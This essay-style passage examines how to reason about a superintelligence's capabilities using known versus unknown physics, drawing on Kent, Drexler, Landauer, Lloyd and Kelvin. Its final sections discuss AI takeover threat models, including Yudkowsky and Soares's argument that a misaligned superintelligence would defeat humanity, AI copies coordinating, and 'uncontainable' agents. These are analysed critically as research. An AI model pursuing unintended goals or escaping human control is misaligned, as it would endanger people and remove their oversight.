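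The two outcomes may not be equal in size either. A government that decides against the enormous machine can change its mind later and still get the cheap energy, but it can't undo the hazard. And if the list of possible laws is infinite, the sum may have no definite value. Imagine that law number n has a credence of 1/2ⁿ and an effect of 2ⁿ lives, with the odd-numbered laws costing lives and the even-numbered ones saving them. The expected number of lives saved is:

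−1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

Pairing the terms from the beginning gives zero, but setting aside the first term and pairing the rest gives −1, so whether the speculations cancel depends on how someone groups them.

### An argument on LessWrong

In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong post from about 2011, jacob_cannell imagines minds that think a million times faster than ours. To them, light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, about as fast as an airliner, and a message to a distant website would take a day or two. He expects civilisations of such minds to grow inwards, into ever smaller and faster computers, instead of spreading to the stars.

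In the comments, several people objected that computers can't keep improving forever. jacob_cannell answered that acceleration was the pattern of all history, and that a theory in which it ended would be needlessly complicated. Civilisations in the far future might create new universes, or make matter and energy from nothing. He suggested that the rate of change follows a formula roughly like this, where t is the time since the Big Bang and B is some date in the future:

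rate = 1/t + 1/(B − t)

The rate is infinite at the Big Bang, falls, and then climbs towards infinity again as time approaches B. A sceptical commenter pointed out that the formula makes the rate negative after B. jacob_cannell replied that the model breaks down at that point and something else happens. The sceptic said that in that case the model provides almost no evidence about whether anyone can create new universes.

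The sceptic then put the objection in terms of probability. Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Known physics explains the trend so far and also implies that it will end. Unknown physics that let computing keep growing would explain the past equally well, so past growth is not evidence for one over the other. The sceptic also saw "no reason to prefer these hypotheses to any others", and concluded that such physics had a low probability both before and after considering the trend.

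When the sceptic pressed him for an answer, jacob_cannell said that thinking about simplicity priors had convinced him that physics was still some way from its final form and that large parts of quantum mechanics were on the wrong track. He was betting that the universe is fundamentally digital, but thought an analog one might allow unlimited computing in a small space. The sceptic asked him to explain the reasoning behind these claims.

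The sceptic had the stronger argument. If physics is far from final, some law is probably missing, but that doesn't make it likely that the missing law allows endless growth in computing. Still, the sceptic's low prior is not entirely secure, because having no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another doesn't give any of them a particular probability. The probability depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and someone who lists only "growth continues" and "growth stops" would give each of them 50 percent. A better reason for a low prior is that several separate limits restrict computing, including the speed of light and the heat that computers produce, and the missing law would have to remove all the ones that matter.

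Some of jacob_cannell's other claims were about known physics, and the sceptic could check those. For example, he suggested that a computer might absorb more disorder from its surroundings than it gave off, and the two could at least agree on what would make that claim false. The sceptic replied that such a computer would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless someone discovered an infinite heat sink, which would require a specific kind of new physics.

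In a different LessWrong thread, another commenter made a similar complaint about elaborate theories of superintelligence, such as those about bargains between minds that can never communicate. He thought these theories had some value as speculation but would be worth more as "reminders of the unknown". He compared them to particle physics before 2012, when physicists correctly expected the Higgs boson but many also expected other new particles and a new symmetry that would explain its mass. They wrote thousands of papers about the details, but experiments found only the Higgs boson.

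This advice seems about right for anyone thinking about superintelligence. A strange example can usefully remind people that a mind might do something they hadn't considered. But it is a mistake to work out the example in detail and then plan as if the details were known.

### Credences with reasons behind them

Kent's 2026 table of credences is the best counterexample to the claim that speculation about unknown physics is arbitrary. He has worked on the foundations of quantum theory for decades, and he says that many readers will find his numbers high.

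| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| Laws that favour some paths of the universe over others | 0.25 |
| Gravity is not quantum | 0.25 |
| Measurements that go beyond quantum theory | 0.1 |
| – these make computing much more powerful in theory | 0.04 |
| – they do so in the medium term | 0.01 |
| New laws connected with consciousness | 0.2 |
| – these make it possible to build a working consciousness meter | 0.15 |
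| – they make computing much more powerful in theory | 0.12 |
| – they do so in the medium term | 0.01 |

One of Kent's reasons is the quantum measurement problem, which he thinks probably requires new physics. Many physicists hope to avoid new physics with the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some world. Kent objects that observers could never refute such a theory, because whatever series of results they saw, the theory would have predicted that somebody would see it. Supporters of many worlds have long disputed this objection.

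He notes that there is no evidence that gravity is quantum. Many physicists believe it has to be, because they think a classical gravitational field combined with quantum matter would allow faster-than-light signals. In 2018 he published a refutation of the best-known argument for this. A newer argument against measurements beyond quantum theory assumes that nothing done to one isolated system can affect another. He answers that no system is truly isolated, because all matter affects all other matter through gravity.

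Kent's argument about consciousness goes back to the psychologist William James. Injuries hurt and food is pleasant, as we would expect if feelings helped animals to survive. If feelings had no effect on what bodies do, evolution could not have shaped them, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence that they match what helps or harms us. Kent infers that there may be laws by which consciousness acts on matter. Many philosophers would say that feelings are brain processes, so they affect behaviour without any new law. Kent grants that every position on consciousness, including his own, has serious problems, and says this is why he spreads his credence widely.

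He gives a simple model of what evidence for the laws that favour some paths would look like. Ten numbered balls start divided equally between two urns. At each of 20 steps, a ball chosen at random moves to the other urn. By chance alone, the number in each urn would hover around five. He then adds a rule that favours sequences in which the number in one urn stays close to a line falling steadily from five to zero. Anyone who watched that urn empty so steadily would soon suspect such a rule, because this would almost never happen by chance. Data could therefore separate this hypothesis from its rival, which isn't possible for the clauses about conditions that have never occurred.

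His table also lets a critic say which step is wrong. If measurements beyond quantum theory exist, his numbers imply a 40 percent chance that they would make computing much more powerful in theory. If they would, his numbers imply a 25 percent chance that this happens in the medium term. A critic could accept the 0.1 but argue that 40 percent is far too high, because engineers could never control such measurements precisely enough.

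Kent has even bet the physicist Renato Renner one case of wine against 100 that physics will have moved beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. If they both care only about the wine, Kent must think the chance of this is higher than about 1 percent, and Renner must think it is lower. The terms are consistent with Kent's published credence.

These numbers are still imprecise. He calls them his considered credences at present, not the result of a calculation, and accepts that other people's could reasonably differ substantially. He argues that research would still be worth supporting if the credences were a thousand times smaller, because the possible impact is so large, unless Pascal's mugging turns out to require a very large discount. His credence of 0.01 for more powerful computing would then be one in 100,000.

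### Humans first, and the risk from colliders

Kent hypothesizes that humans have perhaps 30 years left, and maybe significantly fewer, to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over. In that case, he argues, the only discoveries that could affect people's well-being beyond that period are those that change how AI develops. A new kind of computing could do this, perhaps by making machine learning much more powerful. He would much prefer humans to discover it while they are still designing AI systems and building in safeguards. If AI systems discovered it later, when they were designing themselves, people might have little influence over what followed.

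The argument depends on the direction of the effect as well as its size. A discovery that made machine learning much more powerful would also help whoever was building AI most carelessly, and it could leave less time to work out safeguards. Kent's preference is sound if people can steer AI well during that time, and he says expert opinion on this ranges "from hubris to despair". Physicists also now give so many of their calculations to AI that it is getting harder to say who made a discovery.

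His insistence on multiplying probability by impact comes from an earlier dispute. Around 2000, some people worried that a particle collider might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks that would convert ordinary matter into more of the same until they had consumed the Earth. Physicists assessed the risk and put an upper limit on it. One limit was 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 50,000, which may sound reassuring. Kent multiplied it by the roughly six billion people then alive:

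2 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 10⁵ lives

Most safety committees would not approve an experiment that would kill 100,000 people on average. He also thought the calculation should include everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future, which raised the figure to very roughly 10¹³ lives. That implies a future population of about 5 × 10¹⁷, so it is much less certain than the figure of 100,000. He reports that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk should count in proportion to its impact.

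The figure of 100,000 lives was an upper limit, and the true risk could have been far smaller or zero. Physicists had better evidence than the advisers with the enormous machine, because cosmic rays have struck the Moon at very high energies for billions of years without destroying it. Kent complained that some of the assessments contained major flaws, and that the people who wrote them treated a small probability as safe enough without considering how bad the outcome would be.

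Kent knows that multiplying probability by impact in this way can lead to Pascal's mugging. He says that before acting on a large product, we should be confident that the probability is not below some figure and the impact is not above another. We should also look for other hypotheses with products just as large. If there are thousands, and they would call for different actions, a large product is no reason to single one out. For comparison, he quotes Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century from nuclear war or climate change as 1 in 100. Ord's book *The Precipice* gives about 1 in 1,000 for each, so Kent's 0.01 for a revolution in computing is ten times either figure, although such a revolution need not be a catastrophe.

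### Four tests

A proposed law of unknown physics is easier to judge if it passes four tests. Its supporters should be able to state it, at least roughly, in a form that others can calculate with. It should agree with existing data, and its supporters should have checked this instead of assuming it. It should solve a problem that people already knew about, which gives them a reason to consider it besides its exciting consequences. And there should be a possible experiment whose result could count against it.

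| Proposal | Stated law | Agrees with existing data | Known problem it solves | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU(5), as of 1974 | Yes | Yes | Why the electron's charge is exactly opposite to the proton's | Watch for decaying protons |
| Classical gravity acting on quantum matter | Yes, in several versions | Yes, for some versions | How to combine gravity with quantum theory | Try to entangle two small objects through gravity |
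| New laws connected with consciousness | Only in some versions | Only if the effects are subtle | Why feelings suit survival | Look for anomalies in quantum computers, or use human observers in quantum experiments |
| Faster-than-light signals by some unspecified law | No | Nobody can check | None | None |
| The hazard in the advisers' example | Barely | Yes, because its inventor made sure of it | None | Only building the machine |

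Requiring a stated law prevents people from changing the hypothesis to suit the conclusion. If the hypothesis solves a known problem, it has an advantage over all the other clauses of the same length, because it explains something they don't. An experiment lets evidence overcome differences between priors, including those that come from the choice of language.

Of Kent's own hypotheses, non-quantum gravity passes easily. The laws connected with consciousness do less well, because he is still struggling even to sketch a theory in which consciousness affects matter and is also well adapted to survival. Yet his table implies a 60 percent chance that such laws, if they exist, would make computing much more powerful in theory. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate this for laws that nobody has written down, so that row is probably the least trustworthy in the table.

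A proposal can pass all four tests and still be false. SU(5) passed them, as did many theories with extra particles that physicists expected to find alongside the Higgs boson. Experiments then ruled out the simplest version of SU(5) and many versions of the other theories, and physicists changed their minds.

A proposal can also fail some of the tests and still be true. In 1930, someone who suspected that people would one day release large amounts of energy from atoms could not have stated a law for it. But the suspicion agreed with the data and was relevant to a known problem, since physicists did not yet know which reactions keep the Sun hot. That would have justified more experiments on atomic nuclei, but not a forecast of the atomic bomb.

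## Reasoning from known physics only

A forecaster can also set aside unknown physics and ask what known physics allows. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for this in the third chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986), his book about building things with molecular machines. Like Popper, he held that predicting the content of new scientific knowledge is "logically impossible", but he thought predicting the details of future technology was "merely difficult". In his example, scientists used their understanding of optics to predict how sharp the Voyager spacecraft's pictures of Saturn's rings would be before its cameras were built, but they could not predict what the pictures would show.

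Drexler uses only well-tested physical law and conservative designs to work out what future technology could do, a method he calls exploratory engineering. He gives the example of rockets in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). In the early twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques or expertise to build large rockets, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure.

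The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central calculation in 1903. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns its fuel, its speed increases by:

v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so m₀/m₁ has to be about 8.5. Fuel and oxygen then make up 88 percent of the rocket's mass at launch, leaving 12 percent for the tanks, engines and cargo. That is difficult but possible, and it gets easier if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way up. Tsiolkovsky had no idea how to build the engines or the guidance system, according to a review on the website Fourmilab. He was right that a rocket could reach orbit, but the one that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned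 kerosene instead of hydrogen.

### Margins and alternatives

Exploratory engineers can't test their designs, so they have to leave plenty of room for error. In an appendix to *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on molecular machines, Drexler rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. In *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, Phoenix quotes Drexler's modest aim of describing "lower bounds to the performance" of physically possible devices.

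Suppose an engineer's estimate of a strut's strength could be wrong by a factor of two. If the design needs only a quarter of the estimated strength, the strut will still hold. A manufacturer could not use such a heavy strut, because a competitor would sell a lighter and cheaper machine, but an exploratory engineer can, because they aren't selling the machine.

Having several possible designs for each part of a machine also helps. Suppose a machine has ten parts, with five designs for each, and every design has an even chance of working. The chance that at least one design works is 97 percent for a single part and 73 percent for all ten. With only one design per part, the machine would have about one chance in a thousand of working. This arithmetic assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently, but if all five designs for a part rely on the same mistaken idea about how atoms stick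 together, they will all fail.

Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, describes nearly the same method and compares it to theoretical computer science, whose practitioners work out what is easy, hard or impossible and leave the implementation to others. He excludes wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and breakthroughs in weather forecasting, because they would need better science as well as better engineering. He insists that the method establishes what can happen, not what will. To explore which possibilities might be profitable, he also wrote imaginary business plans, including one for a gold mine on Mars.

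Szabo goes too far when he adds that long-range projections ignoring this kind of work are "at best complete nonsense". A demographer can usefully estimate the world's population in 2080 without considering molecular machines.

### From possible to built

Drexler's main proposal was a factory whose molecular machinery would assemble products with every atom in its intended place. A committee reviewing American nanotechnology research examined the idea in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that the technical arguments used accepted science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's. But it pointed out that proving a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it, and concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such factories could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted". Drexler later called the assessment favourable in an opinion piece for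 the Oxford Martin School, although the committee was favourable only about his physics and remained undecided about the factories.

Some molecular machines clearly work, because living cells are full of them. Richard Jones, a physicist and one of Drexler's best-informed critics, accepts this in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. The dispute is about stiff, diamond-like machines, which biology never produced. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) finds that the mathematics in Drexler's book *Nanosystems* holds up well enough to be interesting, although the machines might be slower or weaker than Drexler calculated. But he found only a handful of relevant experiments. In one of the best, from 2003, Japanese researchers used the tip of a microscope to pick single silicon atoms off a cold surface and put them back. That is far short of building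 the robot arm in *Nanosystems*, which has about four million atoms.

Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but criticises the predictions he bases on it. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that knowing a technology is possible is very little help in predicting when it will arrive. Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with steady progress for a few more centuries, or with progress ten times slower that lasted for millennia. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*. He estimated that the rest would take one to three centuries, though his own figures imply about 60 to 240 years at a steady pace. He also thought Drexler had no argument for expecting the change to be sudden, and was naive to expect that people would feel they had enough once goods became cheap.

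Drexler's record on timing supports Hanson. According to *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, *Engines of Creation* predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, and none existed by 2016. But Hanson's estimate extrapolates from the pace of human researchers. One of his readers replied that it would be reasonable to expect faster progress if machine intelligence did much of the work, and Drexler has since made a similar case in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. A superintelligence could greatly shorten the design work, but it would still have to get from today's tools to the first machine that could build others.

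### Why designs outlast limits

In a passage from his book *Radical Abundance*, collected in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, Drexler compares physical laws with designs. A physical law is a claim about every possible system, so one counterexample refutes it. One working example is enough to prove a design, because a design is a claim that at least one system can do a certain job.

A limit on technology has the same form as a law, because it rules out every device that would exceed it, including devices nobody has thought of. If L is the performance of the best design that would work under known physics, U is the limit that known physics sets, and C is what technology could really achieve, then:

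L ≤ C ≤ U

The first inequality is safer than the second. New laws have to match the old ones under tested conditions, so a machine that stays within those conditions will go on working, just as bridges designed with Newton's laws still stood after Einstein published general relativity in 1915. The second inequality holds only if the laws used to derive U are complete. A single exception, perhaps in conditions that no experiment has reached, can make it false.

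New physical laws could invalidate a lower bound in rare cases, for instance if the design relied on conditions outside the tested range. Designs fail much more often because someone left out an effect that physicists already understood. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the way wind could make the bridge twist. In 1940, four months after the bridge opened, it twisted in a moderate wind until it collapsed. Generous margins protect a design when the engineer has underestimated an effect, but they may not be enough if the engineer has left it out entirely.

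Upper bounds can also fail without any new physics, and the history of the best-known limits on computing has several examples.

### Landauer's limit

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that this is true only of operations that lose information. Changing a zero to a one and a one to a zero loses no information, because doing it again restores the original. An AND gate, which gives a one only if both its inputs are one, does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give a zero.

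Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. The information has to go somewhere, and if it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, it heats them. At temperature T, the heat is at least:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so a computer running on one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, review recent experiments that have tried to get down to this limit.

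*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts that Landauer also thought most real computations would have to include many of these heat-producing operations, so the minimum heat would grow with the number of steps. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to avoid this. His computer keeps a record of everything it does, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to undo the record step by step. Because it never erases the record, the heat per step can in principle be as small as anyone likes.

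So in about twenty years the theoretical minimum energy dissipated by a logical step fell from kT ln 2 to zero, although nobody had discovered a new physical law. *Nanosystems* uses this result to describe logic gates that dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch. This is below Landauer's figure for erasing a bit at room temperature, but it is allowed if the gate erases nothing.

Anders Sandberg, who has studied physical limits and the long-term future for decades, doubts that computers will entirely avoid using energy to erase bits. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), he explains that reversible gates have to run either very cold or rather slowly. Stray radiation and heat will also flip some bits, and correcting these errors means erasing them. He expects error correction to eventually use the most energy.

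### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates how fast a computer weighing one kilogram could possibly run. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with average energy E to change into a completely distinguishable state, such as a zero changing into a one. Lloyd assumes that each logical operation involves one such change, so the number of operations per second is at most:

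2E/πħ

He then uses all the energy in the computer's mass, E = mc², which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for a kilogram. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The total is the same whether a few gates run quickly or many run slowly, because the gates share the same energy.

Lloyd warns that no one may ever reach the limit. An ordinary laptop falls far short of it, mostly because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, and a machine that released that energy would resemble a fireball. The compact parallel computer in *Nanosystems*, a conservative design, would carry out about 10²¹ instructions a second, which is below the limit by a factor of around 10²⁹. We can't tell from known physics how much of that range a superintelligence could use.

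The derivation of the limit also has a gap. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that performs many operations in the time it takes to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. A clock inside the computer records which step it has reached, but the clock's state is a wave spread over many steps at once. As the wave moves, it overlaps heavily with where it was a moment before, so it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, whether the program has a thousand steps or a billion.

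In Jordan's simplest version, a program with G steps runs at a speed proportional to 1/G and needs an energy proportional to 1/G². The speed per unit of energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. Longer programs need more quantum bits for the clock, so a real limit on speed would have to account for how tightly bits can be packed and how fast signals travel between them. A 2017 review, *Quantum speed limits*, accepts Jordan's point. Lloyd's figure may still be about right for a real kilogram of matter, but energy and quantum mechanics alone do not establish it.

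*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers this limit, so the same laptop could do at most about a thousandth of Lloyd's number of operations if it worked in parallel, and a billionth if it worked one step at a time. The argument relies on untested ideas about gravity and quantum theory, so its limit is less secure than Lloyd's.

### The speed of light

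Light travels at 299,792 kilometres a second in empty space. It covers about ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor, so a signal can't cross a chip wider than that in a single cycle. Sending a message to the nearest star after the Sun and getting a reply would take about eight and a half years.

Sandberg is about 99 percent confident that the speed of light is a true limit, mainly because faster signals would make it possible to send messages into the past. If Alice could send Bob a message faster than light, and someone travelling past Bob at high speed could send it back faster than light too, relativity implies that Alice could receive it before she sent it. Physicists usually take this as proof that such signals are impossible, though Sandberg allows that the universe might just be strange.

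Part of his remaining doubt comes from known physics. The equations of general relativity have solutions with wormholes, shortcuts through curved space that would let a traveller arrive before light that took a longer route outside. Keeping one open seems to require matter with properties that physicists usually assume matter can't have, and nobody has found any such matter.

### Kelvin and the age of the Sun

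Lord Kelvin's work on the Sun is the best example of a limit that failed because the known laws were incomplete. In the nineteenth century nobody knew what kept the Sun hot. Burning could not explain it, because a Sun made of coal would burn out in a few thousand years. Kelvin and fellow physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the energy came from gravity. Matter heats up as it falls together, so a slowly shrinking Sun can keep shining.

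For a star of mass M and radius R, this provides roughly GM²/R of energy, where G is Newton's constant. For the Sun, that is about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it could have shone for about 10¹⁵ seconds, or roughly 30 million years.

| Source of energy | Energy available (joules) | Time it could power the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 6 × 10³⁷ | 5,000 years |
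| Gravitational contraction | 3.8 × 10⁴¹ | 31 million years |
| Fusing a tenth of the Sun's mass | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10 billion years |

The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, around 150 times older than contraction allows. It shines by nuclear fusion, which turns hydrogen into helium and releases about 0.7 percent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. Kelvin could not have included fusion, because the atomic nucleus was unknown until 1911.

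There was evidence against Kelvin at the time. Charles Darwin had estimated that erosion in one part of southern England had taken 300 million years, and many geologists thought the Earth was very old. Kelvin trusted the physics more and concluded that the geologists were wrong. But he did state the assumption his limit depended on. In 1862 he wrote that sunlight could not last for many million years more "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation".

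His arithmetic was sound, and astronomers still use it to work out how long a young star shines before fusion takes over. The calculation correctly gives a lower bound of about 30 million years on how long a star like the Sun can shine. It was wrong only as an upper bound, because fusion lets the star shine for much longer.

Carroll's argument about everyday life makes a repetition less likely today for limits that depend on well-tested conditions. It helps less with limits on machines, such as Lloyd's laptop, that would work in untested conditions.

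### Hempel's dilemma

People often sum up the limits on a superintelligence by saying that it can't break the laws of physics. This claim faces a problem that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised about physicalism, the doctrine that everything that exists is physical. If "physical" means whatever present physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because present physics is incomplete. If it means whatever the final, correct physics will describe, nobody can say what physicalism rules out, because nobody has that physics.

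The sentence about superintelligence is ambiguous in the same way. Kelvin's contemporaries could have said that nothing in the sky can break the laws of physics. If they meant the laws in their textbooks, they were wrong, because the Sun was already breaking those laws. If they meant the true laws, they were right, but they could not have used the statement to work out the Sun's age.

A third reading avoids most of the trouble by including only the present laws, in the range where experiments have tested them:

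| Meaning of "the laws of physics" | Is it true that nothing can break them? | Does this rule out faster-than-light signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's laws, applied everywhere | Perhaps not | Yes, apart from possible wormholes |
| The final laws | Yes, by definition | Only if the final laws do |
| Today's laws within the tested range | Almost certainly | Only for devices that stay within that range |

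On the third reading, the statement still rules out a lot. For example, a superintelligence could not arrange ordinary gears and magnets into an engine that runs forever without fuel.

Even the most trusted laws hold only under certain conditions. Sandberg's example is conservation of energy, which follows from the laws of physics staying the same over time. In general relativity, the universe as a whole doesn't conserve energy in the usual sense. Light from distant galaxies loses energy as space expands, and the energy doesn't go anywhere. An inventor couldn't make use of this in a workshop, because the expansion at that scale is far too small to matter.

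### Civilisations that spread through the universe

Olson (2015) applies the same method to the whole universe. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* asks what would happen to the universe if a few civilisations spread as fast as they could. Olson makes "conservative assumptions on physics, but aggressive assumptions on technology". His civilisations have self-copying spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light, and they can turn ordinary matter into radiation for energy. They can't travel faster than light or make the exotic matter that wormholes seem to need, and he assumes that nearly all dark matter stays permanently out of their control.

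Each civilisation fills a growing sphere, in the same way that bubbles of steam grow in boiling water, so Olson borrows the mathematics that physicists use for bubbles. Let f be the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in each unit of volume, and V(t′,t) the volume that one born at time t′ would have filled by time t. The fraction of the universe that they have not yet reached is:

exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′)

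The integral is the average number of spheres that would cover a given point if the spheres could pass through one another. When that number is one, 37 percent of the universe is still untouched, and when it reaches three, only 5 percent is. Light from the edge of a sphere has only a small lead over the spacecraft, so an astronomer would have little time to observe the sphere before it arrived, and faster growth would leave even less.

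In Olson's scenarios, the civilisations eventually convert between 1 and 5 percent of all matter into radiation. Most matter is dark, so this means roughly between a fifteenth and a third of ordinary matter. He calls the amounts and speeds "effectively pure guesses" and says a reader who disagrees can change the number, even to zero.

Some of this would not pass Szabo's test. Olson suggests converting matter by feeding it into microscopic black holes, which should emit it as radiation, but nobody has observed a black hole doing this. The claim that life could spread from galaxy to galaxy is better supported, because it needs only fast spacecraft that can copy themselves, and we know from cells that matter can be arranged to do that. If someone discovered a way to travel faster than light, Olson's spheres would be too small, but a civilisation could still fill them.

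Sandberg has worked on the same problem. In 2013 he and Stuart Armstrong calculated that a civilisation that could collect all the Sun's energy output would need only about six hours of it to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. In the interview he says that it is easy to make things up about the future, but a physical limit is "a fairly solid thing I can lean on". He admits that people have been wrong about the laws of nature before and that he should expect some nasty surprises.

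Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations might be sleeping to save their energy for the distant future, when the same amount could power about 10³⁰ times as much computing. That would explain why we don't see them. Two years later Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied that the argument assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy only by releasing heat into the cold background of space. The universe today contains plenty of other places to put it, such as matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be. Using these is no less efficient now than it would be later, so a civilisation that wanted to compute would have no reason to wait.

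## What this means for forecasts and safety arguments about AI

People who argue about advanced AI often use physics to support or rule out claims about what a superintelligence could do. If an argument relies on undiscovered laws, we can test whether it needs them by replacing them with consequences of known physics that nobody has worked out yet, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

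The forecast that a superintelligence would cure most cancers does not depend on its understanding physics far better than we do. Tumours consist of ordinary atoms, and a better understanding of cells would support the forecast just as well. But settling the whole Milky Way within a century would require new physics, unless wormholes turn out to be usable. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and nothing else in known physics would get anyone to the far side in time.

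If a conclusion C requires an unknown law L, it cannot be more probable than the law:

P(C) = P(L) × P(C|L) ≤ P(L)

Sandberg is 99 percent confident that the speed of light is a true limit, which leaves a 1 percent chance that faster travel is possible. Suppose that, if a law of physics allows it, there is a 10 percent chance that a superintelligence could find and use that law in time. The forecast about the Milky Way then has a probability of 0.1 percent, without accounting for whether the superintelligence would want to go. Kent's argument that humans should discover new kinds of computing before AI does also depends on a new law, but he states his credence in it, unlike most forecasters who mention unknown physics.

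### Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would develop goals its makers didn't intend, and that everyone would die as a result. In the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", they argue that humanity could not stop it. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, they also answer the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics in that chapter.

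Yudkowsky and Soares's longest online discussion of future technology, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, stays within known physics. One of its examples from biology is algae, which are microscopic solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. They then argue that an engineer could do better than evolution, which has to proceed by small changes that each help on their own. For example, the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond are at least ten times stronger than the forces that hold a folded protein in shape.

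Yudkowsky and Soares also describe two calculations in the style of exploratory engineering. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a barely visible speck of dust. He knew this was a safe estimate because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit. In 1998 Rob Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny diamond or corundum tank holding gas at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he thought it could withstand. By his calculation it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real cell of the same volume, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares think his exact design might well fail, but they expect some design would work.

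Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require molecular machines. They think a superintelligence could probably develop them, but they say this guess "isn't critical" to their book, and the story in its second part leaves out general-purpose manufacturing with atomic precision. The doubtful steps in that story are that many copies of an AI work together, that they get well ahead of other AI systems, and that people don't organise an effective response in time. The book's ending extends far beyond the Earth, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence gets to the limits of physical possibility.

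Other versions of the argument don't need new physics either. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* rests on premises about what AI systems would want, whether they would value human survival, and how soon they would be capable enough to be dangerous. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one speaker points out that Spanish armour mattered a great deal in the conquest of Mexico even though it was just a better version of what the Aztecs had. He expects that AI could give an army a similar advantage by improving familiar equipment.

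The substitution therefore leaves the conclusion as strong or as weak as it was before. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who rejects the book's conclusion has to dispute its answers to questions like these. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics, so pointing this out doesn't counter their argument.

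### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky does appeal to the unknown in his case. Arbital, an explanatory website for which he wrote much of the material on AI, calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can win using facts that we don't know. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but a drawing of an air conditioner would look like nonsense, even though it shows a better solution, because nobody at the time knew the facts that make it work. *Advanced agent properties* concludes that where we don't know all the rules, we may not be able to set a low upper limit on how well an AI could do.

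An air conditioner works because a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when a compressor turns it back into liquid. Nobody in the eleventh century had a theory from which to derive this, so for them it was much closer to unknown physics than to a consequence of known physics that they hadn't worked out. If Carroll is right that we know the laws behind everyday life, our position is different, and someone could accept the story but deny that it could happen to us.

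But people can also be surprised by the consequences of laws they already know. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a ceramic, at a temperature higher than many physicists had thought possible. Within about a year, other researchers had roughly tripled that temperature. Physicists had known the relevant quantum mechanics for sixty years, and they still disagree about exactly how these ceramics work. If a superintelligence had shown them the recipe in 1980, they could not have told from the equations that the ceramic would superconduct.

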